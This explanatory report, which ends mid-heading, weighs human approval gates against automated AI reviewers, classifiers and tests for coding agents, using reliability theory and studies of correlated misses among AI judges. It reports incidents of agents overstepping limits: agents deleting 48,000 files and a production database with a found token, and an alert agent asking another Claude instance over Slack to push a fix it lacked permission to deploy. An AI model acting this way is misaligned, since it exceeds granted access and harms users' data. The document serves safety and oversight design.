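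Intercom automatically approves about 19% of its pull requests. Its agents separately check whether the problem is well described, whether the code does what the description says, and whether the code is safe and logically correct. In a test on old pull requests, they flagged a one-line wording change that the team had assumed was harmless. The new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code, which a reviewer reading only the changed line would have had no reason to check.

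The agents refuse to approve large changes, and they tell the author to split them. Small changes are easier to understand and reverse. But splitting can spread a fault over several pull requests that each look harmless. The volunteers Hossain and colleagues studied had similar trouble judging a single step without seeing the earlier ones.

Intercom's pilot had zero reverts, which is consistent with a true revert rate of up to about 3.7%. In the first four weeks of the wider rollout, another 497 changes went from writing to production without human review, but Intercom gives no separate revert rate for them. It relies instead on a comparison of AI-written and human-written code. On the backend, the revert rate was 0.53% for AI-written changes and 5.39% for human-written ones. On the frontend, the rates were 0.22% and 2.00%, respectively.

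This tenfold difference is between agent-written and human-written code, regardless of who approved it. Agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests and only about 19% skip human review, so people must have reviewed most of the agents' work. Those reviews may partly explain the low revert rates. Engineers may also keep the hardest problems for themselves, which would make human-written code look worse.

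Intercom's strongest result is that downtime from breaking code changes fell by 35% while deployments doubled, so this downtime fell by about two-thirds per deployment. But automated approval was only one of many changes during a company-wide push to double productivity, so its effect is unclear. Intercom also notes that people had approved the code changes behind its past outages, and that most of its largest outages had other causes, such as infrastructure faults, which code review could not have caught.

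### Anthropic's reviewers and its past incidents

Anthropic has moved from automated comments to automated approval for some of its own code. When Anthropic released its review agents to customers in March 2026, its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* stated that the tool would not approve pull requests because that was "still a human call". With the agents' help, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

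Clinton later described automated approvals of which people review only a sample, weighted toward riskier changes. The company sorts its code by risk and reserves human review for regulated or critical parts. *Running an AI-native engineering org* (Fung, 2026) lists what the Claude Code team still takes to human experts, including legal risk, security-sensitive code and product judgement. New review agents start in a shadow mode, where they comment but a person approves, and the security team tries to slip malicious changes past them. Anthropic's advice to customers is more conservative than its own practice. *The AI-Native SDLC playbook* tells them to keep requiring a code owner to approve each merge.

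Clinton estimates that the automated reviewers would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents. This estimate is unusually useful because those bugs did real harm. They had also got past the controls in place at the time, so the estimate roughly measures how much the new reviewers would add to those controls, and a third is a good reason to add them. Justifying the removal of people requires knowing what share of the bugs missed by the automated reviewers a person would stop. Clinton doesn't give that figure, or any revert or incident rate for the changes that Anthropic approves automatically.

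He does describe one occasion when a human review gate worked. Anthropic has an agent that investigates production alerts and can read logs but cannot deploy a fix. After a model upgrade, the agent on its own initiative contacted another Claude instance over Slack and asked it to push the fix. The review gate stopped the change. Tests of the fix might well have passed, because the problem was how the agent had got around the limits on its access.

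### Testing after the merge

Anthropic now merges too many changes for humans to review every one. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that merges to the company's main repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September. Willison (2026), under the same title, describes the company's chart of daily merges, which peaks at 30,401 on September 9. At 30,000 merges a day, reading each change for even one minute would take 500 hours.

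The volume also makes tests that run before a merge less reliable. At 30,000 merges a day, a change arrives about every three seconds. Some 400 other changes would merge during a 20-minute test run, so the tested version of the code would be out of date by the end. Two changes that each pass alone can still break something together. The usual remedy is a merge queue, which tests changes in order against the latest code, but Anthropic found that a queue locking the whole repository was unworkable at this scale. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026), the company now relies more on automated tests that run after changes merge and before it deploys them.

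The later tests run on the combined code that will be deployed, and a failed test can still stop a fault from reaching customers. Until those tests finish, however, other agents and engineers may build on the faulty code, and undoing it then means untangling their work too. Anthropic hasn't published how often faults enter the shared code this way, or how many get past the tests into deployment.

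Teams with fewer changes don't face the same constraint. Base Power's *Merge, Don't Queue* similarly notes that nobody can thoroughly review 200 pull requests a week, but the company moved its tests earlier instead of later. It now runs end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole system, before a change can enter the shared code. Many companies leave these tests until after the merge.

In both arrangements, tests do much of the work that reviewers used to do, just as agents are sending them far more code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding is straining CI* reports a 25-fold rise in CI jobs over six months. The company patched three times the service that selects which tests to run before it found a lasting solution. Such a service can wrongly skip the one test that would have caught a fault in a change no person has read.

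## Whether the later check misses the same errors as the person

The value of human approval depends on how often the person and the later check miss the same errors. Companies usually publish separate catch rates for people and for the automated check, but these rates don't show that overlap.

### What the gate adds

Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only if the misses are independent. A more general rule always holds:

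joint miss rate = later check's miss rate × person's miss rate on the actions that the later check misses

The last term is one minus the person's conditional catch rate, and the person's overall catch rate doesn't appear in the formula. If the person stops 5% of what the later check misses, removing them lets about 5% more harmful actions through. The number doubles if the person stops 50% and grows tenfold if they stop 90%.

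The overall rates limit how many of the check's misses a person could have stopped, since that number can't exceed the person's total stops. But the limits are often too wide to be useful. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers refused 143 dangerous commands and the classifier let through 116. Those two totals are consistent with the testers having refused all 116 or none of them.

### Four counts from Anthropic's experiment

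Anthropic also published how many commands only the classifier stopped and how many only the tester stopped. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic doesn't report conditional catch rates, but they follow from these counts. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. If their refusals had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Adding the testers to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. The classifier stopped 88% of the commands that the testers approved.

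The 116 misses may not be independent, because the number of different commands is unknown. If they were independent, a gap between six and 16 would rarely arise by chance. But if three or four commands account for most of the classifier's misses, the 5.2% mainly reflects how people reacted to those few.

For these testers and commands, a team that replaced the person with the classifier would have lost very little. But that result applies only to a check used in place of the person. Tests check what the code does, not the command, so the 5.2% can't be used as the share of errors missed by the tests that a reviewer would catch.

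It may not hold for other people using the same classifier either. On real actions, the classifier usually erred by treating the user as having agreed to something they hadn't, and the user is the best judge of what they agreed to. Someone who skims most prompts may still notice an unexpected request to overwrite a shared branch. The testers had much less opportunity to use this knowledge because the dangerous command was unrelated to their instructions.

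Suppose that in real use the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions, and that users stop 13.6% of harmful actions overall, as the testers did, but 60% of those the classifier misses. With both in place, 6.8% of harmful actions get through. Without the user, 17% do, which is two and a half times as many. Removing the user therefore does far more damage than in the experiment, even though their overall catch rate is just as poor.

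### Why separate checks miss the same things

Two checks can miss the same errors even if neither influences the other. Reliability engineers studied this problem in the 1980s in N-version programming. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The hope was that separate teams would make different mistakes.

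Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that working separately isn't enough. Their model gives each input a difficulty, which is the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If an input's difficulty is θ, two programmers picked at random both fail on it with probability θ². The average over all inputs is then:

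average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be just the first term on the right. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

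The discrepancy is much larger when a few cases are very hard. Imagine that one harmful action in ten is hard, and that two checks each miss 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Each check misses 10.5% overall. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of harmful actions would get past both checks, but the actual figure is 3.8%. An action that the first check misses has a 57% chance of being hard, so the second check's chance of missing it rises from 10.5% to 36%.

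Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average on two of every 10,000 inputs. Getting the majority vote's failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 versions, compared with five if the versions failed independently. The 17 is only an illustration, because nobody had good measurements of the spread of difficulty and Eckhardt and Lee chose it themselves.

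In their model, adding versions can make a system less reliable, because the majority will be wrong on any input that most programmers get wrong. This doesn't apply to a series of gates where any one gate can stop the action. An extra gate cannot let more harm through unless it changes how the other gates work, but it may add much less protection than its own catch rate suggests.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

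Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write the same small program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

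The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

An overall success rate can be misleading. A Virginia program was right on 99.8% of all inputs, but it failed on 94 of the 97 inputs on which an Irvine program failed. It would have been almost useless as a backup for the Irvine program.

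Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' mathematics. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused these faults. By their preliminary count, about half of the faults involved two or more programs. They suggest that compilers and tests may find ordinary slips most easily, leaving a disproportionate share of faults that many people make.

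The experiment started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment's student programmers had followed too casual a process and tested inadequately. They cited their own six-version experiment, in which only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. Their critics hadn't published the statistics needed to test independence. A later NASA study of 20 versions tested independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, and one of the critics belonged to that research group.

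The reply is the better argument on independence alone. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process would reduce the overlap, but they hadn't measured by how much.

On average, a single program in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on 0.07% of inputs and a vote among three failed on 0.004%. That is a large improvement, but independent failures would have given a rate of roughly 0.0001%. *Modelling software design diversity*, a later review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement on how much. Approval gates call for the same caution. When failures are correlated, a second layer adds less protection than multiplying the failure rates suggests, and only measurement can show whether it still adds enough.

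### Checks that find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all programmers find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller extended it in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that what is hard for one team may be easy for another. The joint failure rate is the product of the two separate rates plus the covariance of the two difficulties. This covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. If the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the two layers fail together less often than independence predicts.

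Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the same mathematics to methods of finding faults in a single program, such as testing and inspection. Repeating one method can at best match the prediction that assumes independence, and in practice it will do worse because some faults are always harder to find than others. Combining two different methods can do better than that prediction. They thought this unlikely for separately written programs but more plausible for fault-finding methods, because testing and inspection can be good at finding different faults.

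Suppose half of all harmful changes break something, and the other half work as written but aren't what the user wanted. Tests miss 10% of the first kind and 70% of the second, while a reviewer misses 70% of the first and 10% of the second. Each misses 40% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 16% of harmful changes, but in this example both miss only 7%. The reviewer catches 60% of harmful changes overall and 82.5% of those that get past the tests.

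These numbers are invented, but tests and reviewers could plausibly catch different errors. In the customer-table migration, tests would catch a syntax error but not the lost phone numbers, which a reviewer who knows the customers might notice.

Littlewood and colleagues add that a method can find many faults without making a program much more reliable, because some faults cause far more failures than others. Similarly, some harmful actions do far more damage than others. A reviewer who catches only 5% of what the tests miss may be worth keeping if that 5% includes the actions that delete databases, so a team should measure the conditional catch rate by damage as well as by number.

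The difficulty models describe working checks that still miss the same cases. A common cause, such as an outage at the company that supplies both AI reviewers, can disable several layers whether the case is hard or easy. Engineers often describe this risk with the beta factor, which Yang (2026) defines in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* as the conditional probability that a common cause disables the other channels too.

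If each of two checks is unavailable 1% of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that disables both, then both are unavailable about 0.11% of the time. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.01%. Adding a third check with the same dependency would barely help, because the shared cause would disable it too. A person who doesn't need the failed service may still be able to stop an action, although they may also depend on the same dashboard or login system.

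### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

Yang tested whether modern checks on AI agents fail independently, using 1,119 example actions, 560 of which were labeled as actions a check should block. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules, each matching a particular pattern in the text of an action. The others were four language models acting as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. The judges saw each proposed action without its description, which often revealed that the action was dangerous.

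| Pair of checks | Missed separately | Expected if independent | Missed together | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

One of these judges missed 59 harmful actions. Of those, the other judge stopped 30 and the rules stopped 52, even though the rules were less accurate overall. A team that chose its second layer by each check's separate miss rate would have picked the other judge, which stopped fewer of the actions the first judge missed.

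The last column of the table shows a measure that Yang proposes, the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate if each had the pair's typical miss rate. The typical miss rate is the geometric mean of the two layers' rates (the square root of their product). The measure is the logarithm of the joint miss rate divided by the logarithm of the typical miss rate. For the two judges, that is ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054), or about 1.32, so together they caught about as many errors as one and a third independent judges would.

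The measure can be misleading when one layer is much weaker than the other. The miss rates of Anthropic's testers and classifier are so unequal that their score would be 1.88 even if the testers had caught nothing that the classifier missed. Their actual score of 1.92 is therefore weak evidence of independence, although it is close to the score for two independent layers. Yang reports this minimum alongside each score for that reason. The conditional catch rate is easier to interpret for a decision about one gate.

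Improving one check doesn't necessarily help the combined checks catch more errors. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the miss rate of the rules alone fell by a fifth. But the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, because the judges were already catching the cases those rules covered. A vendor could truthfully advertise the lower miss rate, but a customer who already had the judges would gain no protection from the added rules.

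Yang's results also depend on whether referring an action to a person counts as catching it. The OpenAI judge asked for human review on 47 of the 560 harmful actions. It missed 1.4% of the 560 if those referrals count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on how referrals were counted, and counting them as caught always made the judge that asked for help most often look better. A team that removes its human reviewers should use the 9.8% figure, unless its software holds referred actions until someone responds. With referrals counted as misses, any two of the judges together were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and a judge together were worth 1.9 to 2.1.

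Yang's study is not enough reason to treat rules and a judge as two independent layers everywhere. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, whereas an attacker who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but the data were too limited to establish independence, and a planned statistical test of independence failed. Yang also developed the system that the rules come from, and most of the examples come from the same project.

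The rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set of unfamiliar actions involving cloud services and infrastructure. A check that misses half of all harmful actions will let through about half of those its partner misses, even if their errors are independent. Yang also tested the checks on 558 risky shell scripts from another research team. Every check missed most of them, and the combination of rules and a judge scored only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

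The contrast between the two kinds of pair is still convincing for these checks. Yang had to repeat the tests because the provider had silently substituted an older model for one of the judges in part of the main run. The contrast appeared again with the versions of the Anthropic models held fixed. But the study included no human reviewers, so it can't show whether a person's misses overlap with a judge's as much as another judge's do.

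### Errors that different models share

Yang tested whether a model from another company would catch different errors, using a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Yang found that its misses overlapped with those of the American models about as much as the American models' misses overlapped with each other. Two larger studies of earlier models help to explain why.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

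This kind of agreement measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong (the joint miss rate). It matters most when one model checks another's work. Kim and colleagues also used models as judges and found that each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An AI reviewer that shares a coding agent's misunderstanding will approve the agent's code for the same reason.

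In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

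Both studies used exam-style questions and models that are now well behind the best available. Yang found the same pattern in newer judges reviewing agent actions, which makes it harder to dismiss as a feature of old models. A second model can still help despite the shared errors. In Yang's main comparison, the second judge stopped about half of what the first one missed. That is a substantial gain for an inexpensive check, but far less than the 89.5% expected from the second judge's overall record.

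The overlap is most worrying when one product writes a change and reviews it, as GitHub now allows Copilot to do. A separate session with fresh instructions can catch slips, such as a forgotten condition, because a model won't necessarily make the same slip twice. It is less likely to correct a wrong assumption about the software that the model makes every time. A human approver who understands the customers' data could add more here than their average catch rate suggests, but only if the approval request gives them enough information to apply that knowledge.

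The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that the cost of writing each version separately used to be a major obstacle to running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, and that people have begun experimenting with this now that language models have reduced the cost. Asking one language model for ten versions solves the cost problem, but it resembles the situation in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where all versions come from the same population and tend to fail on the same inputs.

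### When the agent writes its own tests

Tests run the code and compare the result with a fixed expectation, so a persuasive explanation can't change the outcome, as it might with an AI reviewer. But if the coding agent decides what to test and what the right answer is, the same misunderstanding can end up in both the code and the tests.

In the migration, for example, an agent that assumes each customer has only one phone number will probably invent test customers with one number each, so repeating the test wouldn't reveal the fault.

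In their reply to critics, Knight and Leveson argue that if many human programmers tend to make a certain error, the people who prepare the test data probably will too. They cite Shimeall and Leveson's study of eight programs, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. When one agent writes both the code and the tests, even the separation between programmer and tester is gone.

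Tests that use mocks are especially likely to repeat their author's mistakes. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service, that gives prearranged responses. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, and they let developers test a payment failure without charging anyone's card. But a mock behaves the way its author thinks the real component behaves, and the author may be wrong. If an agent wrongly believes that a service returns an empty list when it finds nothing, it may write code that expects an empty list and a mock that returns one. The test will then pass even though the code will fail when the real service returns an error.

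Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for mocks in more than 1.2 million commits (saved sets of code changes) for *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* The commits were from 2025, in 2,168 repositories set up for use with coding agents. Tests were added or changed in 23% of commits by agents, compared with 13% of other commits. Among these test-changing commits, 36% of those by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others.

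The first comparison favours agents, since it suggests that they work on tests more often than people do. The second is a reason to examine those tests before relying on them. It doesn't show that the tests miss more bugs, because Hora and Robbes counted mocks rather than bugs, and some code can hardly be tested without mocks. Agents may also get more of the jobs that call for mocks. In repositories where agents were more active, the gap was slightly smaller, at 36% against 28%. The researchers identified agents by the names recorded in each commit, so work that a person did with unrecorded AI help would have counted as human.

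A passing test gives more independent evidence when its expected answer comes from somewhere other than the agent's understanding of the task. That answer can come from tests that existed before the change, provided the agent hasn't rewritten them to fit, or from a copy of real data with private details protected. For the migration, a developer could write a short check that compares each customer's distinct phone numbers before and after the script runs on such a copy, and fails if any number has disappeared. Nobody has to guess that customers with two numbers are at risk, because those customers are already in the data.

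## Damage that a later check finds too late

The argument's third premise is that the later check catches errors in time, but a check can detect an error without preventing any of its harm. A test that fails before a release keeps the fault from reaching customers, while a team that gets an alarm after a deletion learns only that the data is gone. People say that both checks "caught" the mistake, so a later check's miss rate is useful for deciding whether to remove human approval only if late catches count as misses.

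A simple model separates the harm that a faster check would reduce from the harm that it wouldn't:

harm = damage per second × (seconds until the check acts + seconds until the action stops) + fixed loss that nobody can undo

The first part grows for as long as the action runs. If an agent puts the wrong prices on a shop's website, the shop loses money on each sale, and a monitor that detects the error within a minute prevents most of the loss that would build up in an hour. The fixed loss is complete as soon as the action happens. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, even a fast check afterward can't take it back.

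The formula applies only while the action is still running. If the action finishes before the check acts, the harm is whatever the whole action could do, no matter how soon afterward the check runs.

### 48,000 files in 103 seconds

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, a Russian article whose title quotes the agent admitting it had broken something. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed the size of the loss.

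The developer had asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project. The existing script couldn't do this in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first. The mirror contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another location on the disk. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed them into the working project and deleted what it found there. Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the mirror.

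At an average of 468 live files a second, the script could delete about 28,000 files before a monitor that runs once a minute stops it. If the script started at a random moment between two runs, the average loss would be about 14,000 files. These figures assume that the monitor stops the script itself. If it sends an alert instead and the developer takes two minutes to respond, the script will have finished. Keeping the loss below 1,000 files would require detecting and stopping the script within about two seconds.

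The monitor would also have to recognise the deletions as wrong. Deleting thousands of files was part of the job, so a high count alone wouldn't show a problem. The script had already ended when the agent itself told the developer to stop and read its message.

A short timeout may not help either. A user's report on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, describes a Codex agent that tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently emptied the whole workspace instead. The command timed out after about 14 seconds. At the speed of the September case, a command could delete about 6,500 files in that time.

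The number of files is only a rough measure of damage. The script also reached the folder that holds the project's Git history, from which a developer would normally restore deleted files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that this history was unrecoverable. If the script reached that folder early, stopping it after two seconds might have saved most of the files but not the history.

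It isn't clear that a person at an approval gate would have done better. They would have been asked to approve running a cleanup script, which was a reasonable step, and the fault lay in how the script treated an obscure kind of folder. A trial run that only counted the files would have been more revealing, because the total was more than seven times the number in the mirror. The developer also admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. With one, the developer would have lost little more in the same 103 seconds than the time needed to download the project again.

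### What can be undone, and at what price

Whether a deletion is permanent therefore depends on what other copies exist, as well as on the command.

| Kind of action | Examples | What a later check can still achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edit to a file whose earlier version is saved, a deletion with an undo period | Restore the earlier state within minutes |
| Reversible at a cost | A database that someone must restore from a backup, a payment that the recipient agrees to return | Shorten the outage and reduce the repair work |
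| Irreversible | A disclosed secret, a delivered message, a payment that the recipient keeps, a deleted sole copy | Limit what follows, for example by cancelling a leaked password |

The middle row covers a wide range of damage. An account in the AI Incident Database describes how the owner of an online course platform recovered its production database in February 2026. The owner didn't know at first whether Amazon Web Services had a copy. Shortly after midnight the owner paid Amazon for faster support, and half an hour later learned that it still had a snapshot. After a day offline, the platform came back at about 10 p.m. with all its data, including 1.9 million rows in one table.

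Restoring a database can also erase good data, and it usually erases more the longer a mistake goes unnoticed. Volume backups at Railway, a hosting company, return a database to the time of a fixed snapshot, so any valid orders placed since then disappear along with the mistake. Restoring a backup also removes any newer ones, so someone who chooses too old a snapshot can't switch to a later one. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which can return the database to any moment in a stored period. That helps if someone knows when the mistake happened and notices it before many valid changes have followed.

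A Swedish television production shows how severe such damage can be, although the evidence that AI was involved is poor. In October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet cited unnamed sources who said that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the second series of *The Challenge Sverige*. Gil (2026) relayed the claim in English in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a technical breakdown and said it knew nothing about AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*). After investigating, TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, and said no AI was involved (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

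Unless better evidence appears, the case shouldn't count as an agent failure, but the loss is still a useful example of damage that is slow to repair. The raw footage survived, so editors can cut the series again. However, the original edit took hundreds of days of work, by Örn's account, and the premiere has moved from November to 2027.

### PocketOS and the backups that one token could delete

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, described the incident the next day, before anyone knew whether the data could be saved. According to Crane's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment,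 a practice copy of the system, when it found a credential that didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway.

The agent searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. It then sent Railway a single command that deleted the production database and the backups attached to the volume in nine seconds. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but even a monitor that raised the alarm after ten seconds would have been too late to stop the deletion.

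PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway did recover the data. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane's update saying so, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, puts the recovery two days after the loss. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, states that the customer got all its data back. The deletion was therefore reversible, but the harm included a weekend of disrupted business that restoring the data could not undo.

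Crane had created the token to manage domain names and wrote that every Railway token has full power over an account. Abdelwahab replied that Railway also offers tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that this token had the widest access possible and that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits control where a token works but don't seem to control what it can do there, so a token for managing the production site's domains might still have been able to delete its database.

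Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane cites a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the command made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site for every customer. Either way, PocketOS couldn't restore recent data without Railway's help, and 30 hours after the deletion Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

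A backup is not a separate layer if the credential that can delete the data can also delete the backup. It still protects against a mistake inside the database, such as a bad update to one table. But it adds nothing against an agent that holds the token and deletes the volume, because the same token lets the agent remove the data and the backup together. Making the backup job more reliable wouldn't change this. The backup needs a different credential that the agent can't find or use.

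Having many copies doesn't help if one command can delete them all. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the systems of a $124 billion Australian fund, with no AI agent involved. Copies in another Google region didn't prevent the loss, and the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. A separate backup also has to work, and GitLab found in 2017 that several of its backups didn't.

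The written rules at PocketOS had a similar weakness. Cursor's instructions and the company's own project rules both told the agent not to run destructive commands. Crane observes that both safeguards failed at once, which is unsurprising because both depended on the same agent obeying them. When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had guessed only staging would be affected. This is weak evidence of why it happened, since a model's explanation after the fact may not describe what caused the action.

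A person asked to approve this command would have had a better chance of catching the problem than the developer in the September case, because the command contained the word "volumeDelete" and nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask for approval before running commands.

### Adding time to undo

Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API, the interface that programs use, deleted volumes immediately. After the incident, Railway gave the API the same 48-hour delay and postponed the deletion of backups too. A later check can now find a mistaken deletion in time to reverse it. Crane took ten minutes to raise the alarm, so a 48-hour delay would have left plenty of time to reverse the deletion.

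An undo period works only if detection and response are both complete before it ends. In the customer-table migration, the first complaint about a missing mobile number might arrive after three weeks, long after a 48-hour period had ended. The agent's credential also must not allow it to shorten the period, or the agent could still permanently delete the data in two steps instead of one.

The protection may also cover only one of the ways the same data can be lost. In the Railway support forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer had run a command that removes a group of tables and everything that depends on them, and asked for the kind of recovery PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the two situations were very different, because PocketOS had lost a whole volume and Railway keeps safeguards for deletions at that level. The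 migration that deletes the "mobile" column is like the customer's command, since it destroys data inside a database but leaves the volume in place.

### When undoing is better than asking

Those who favour removing human approval can fairly argue that disasters like these don't represent ordinary work. Version control can restore an edited file in seconds if someone saved the earlier version. In the sample that Trębacz and colleagues describe, about 93% of Codex's actions stayed in the sandbox, although even there an agent can delete the only copy of a file.

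When mistakes are easy to undo, a later check can be better than a prompt as well as less annoying, because a test can examine what a command did, while a person at the prompt has to predict what it will do. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 edits, five of them are wrong, and the tests find each one soon enough for a developer to undo it in ten minutes. Undoing all five would take 50 minutes. Hossain and colleagues measured a median time of 16 seconds for a conventional prompt. At that rate, approving every edit would take almost four and a half hours, and the person would still miss some of the bad ones.

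The result changes if one of the 1,000 actions would destroy something that takes 200 hours to rebuild. A person who spends the same four and a half hours answering prompts and stops only 13.6% of such actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would save 27 hours on average. A classifier that blocks 89% would save 178 hours and take almost none of the person's time. The possibility of lasting damage is therefore a strong reason to check actions before they run, but a person doesn't have to do the checking.

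### Actions that still need a check beforehand

A later check finds damage too late when an action has sent something outside the team's control. A company can cancel a leaked password, but it can't recover what an intruder has already copied, and it can't cancel a customer's leaked medical history. It may get a payment back if the recipient cooperates, but a fraudster won't cooperate. It can send a correction to a message, but the recipient may already have acted on the original. Futurism mentions an agent at Meta that gave advice it wasn't authorised to share and caused a critical security incident.

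A later check also comes too late when an agent deletes the only copy of something or removes the means of recovery, for example by deleting backups, erasing version history or shortening an undo period. Removing the means of recovery may do no visible harm at the time, so a monitor looking for outages would miss it. A check is also too late if a change's faults surface only after the old data is gone, as with the lost phone numbers.

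Sorting actions by reversibility is difficult. Deleting an old mirror is normally harmless because the agent can build another, and deleting a staging volume usually does little harm. Both agents appear to have thought they were doing something like this, so a rule that let agents delete disposable copies without approval would have covered both commands as the agents understood them. A team that assigns approval by reversibility therefore has to consider everything a command can reach with its access, including the folders a link points to and the production systems a token can change.

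## How people and agents behave when they expect a later check

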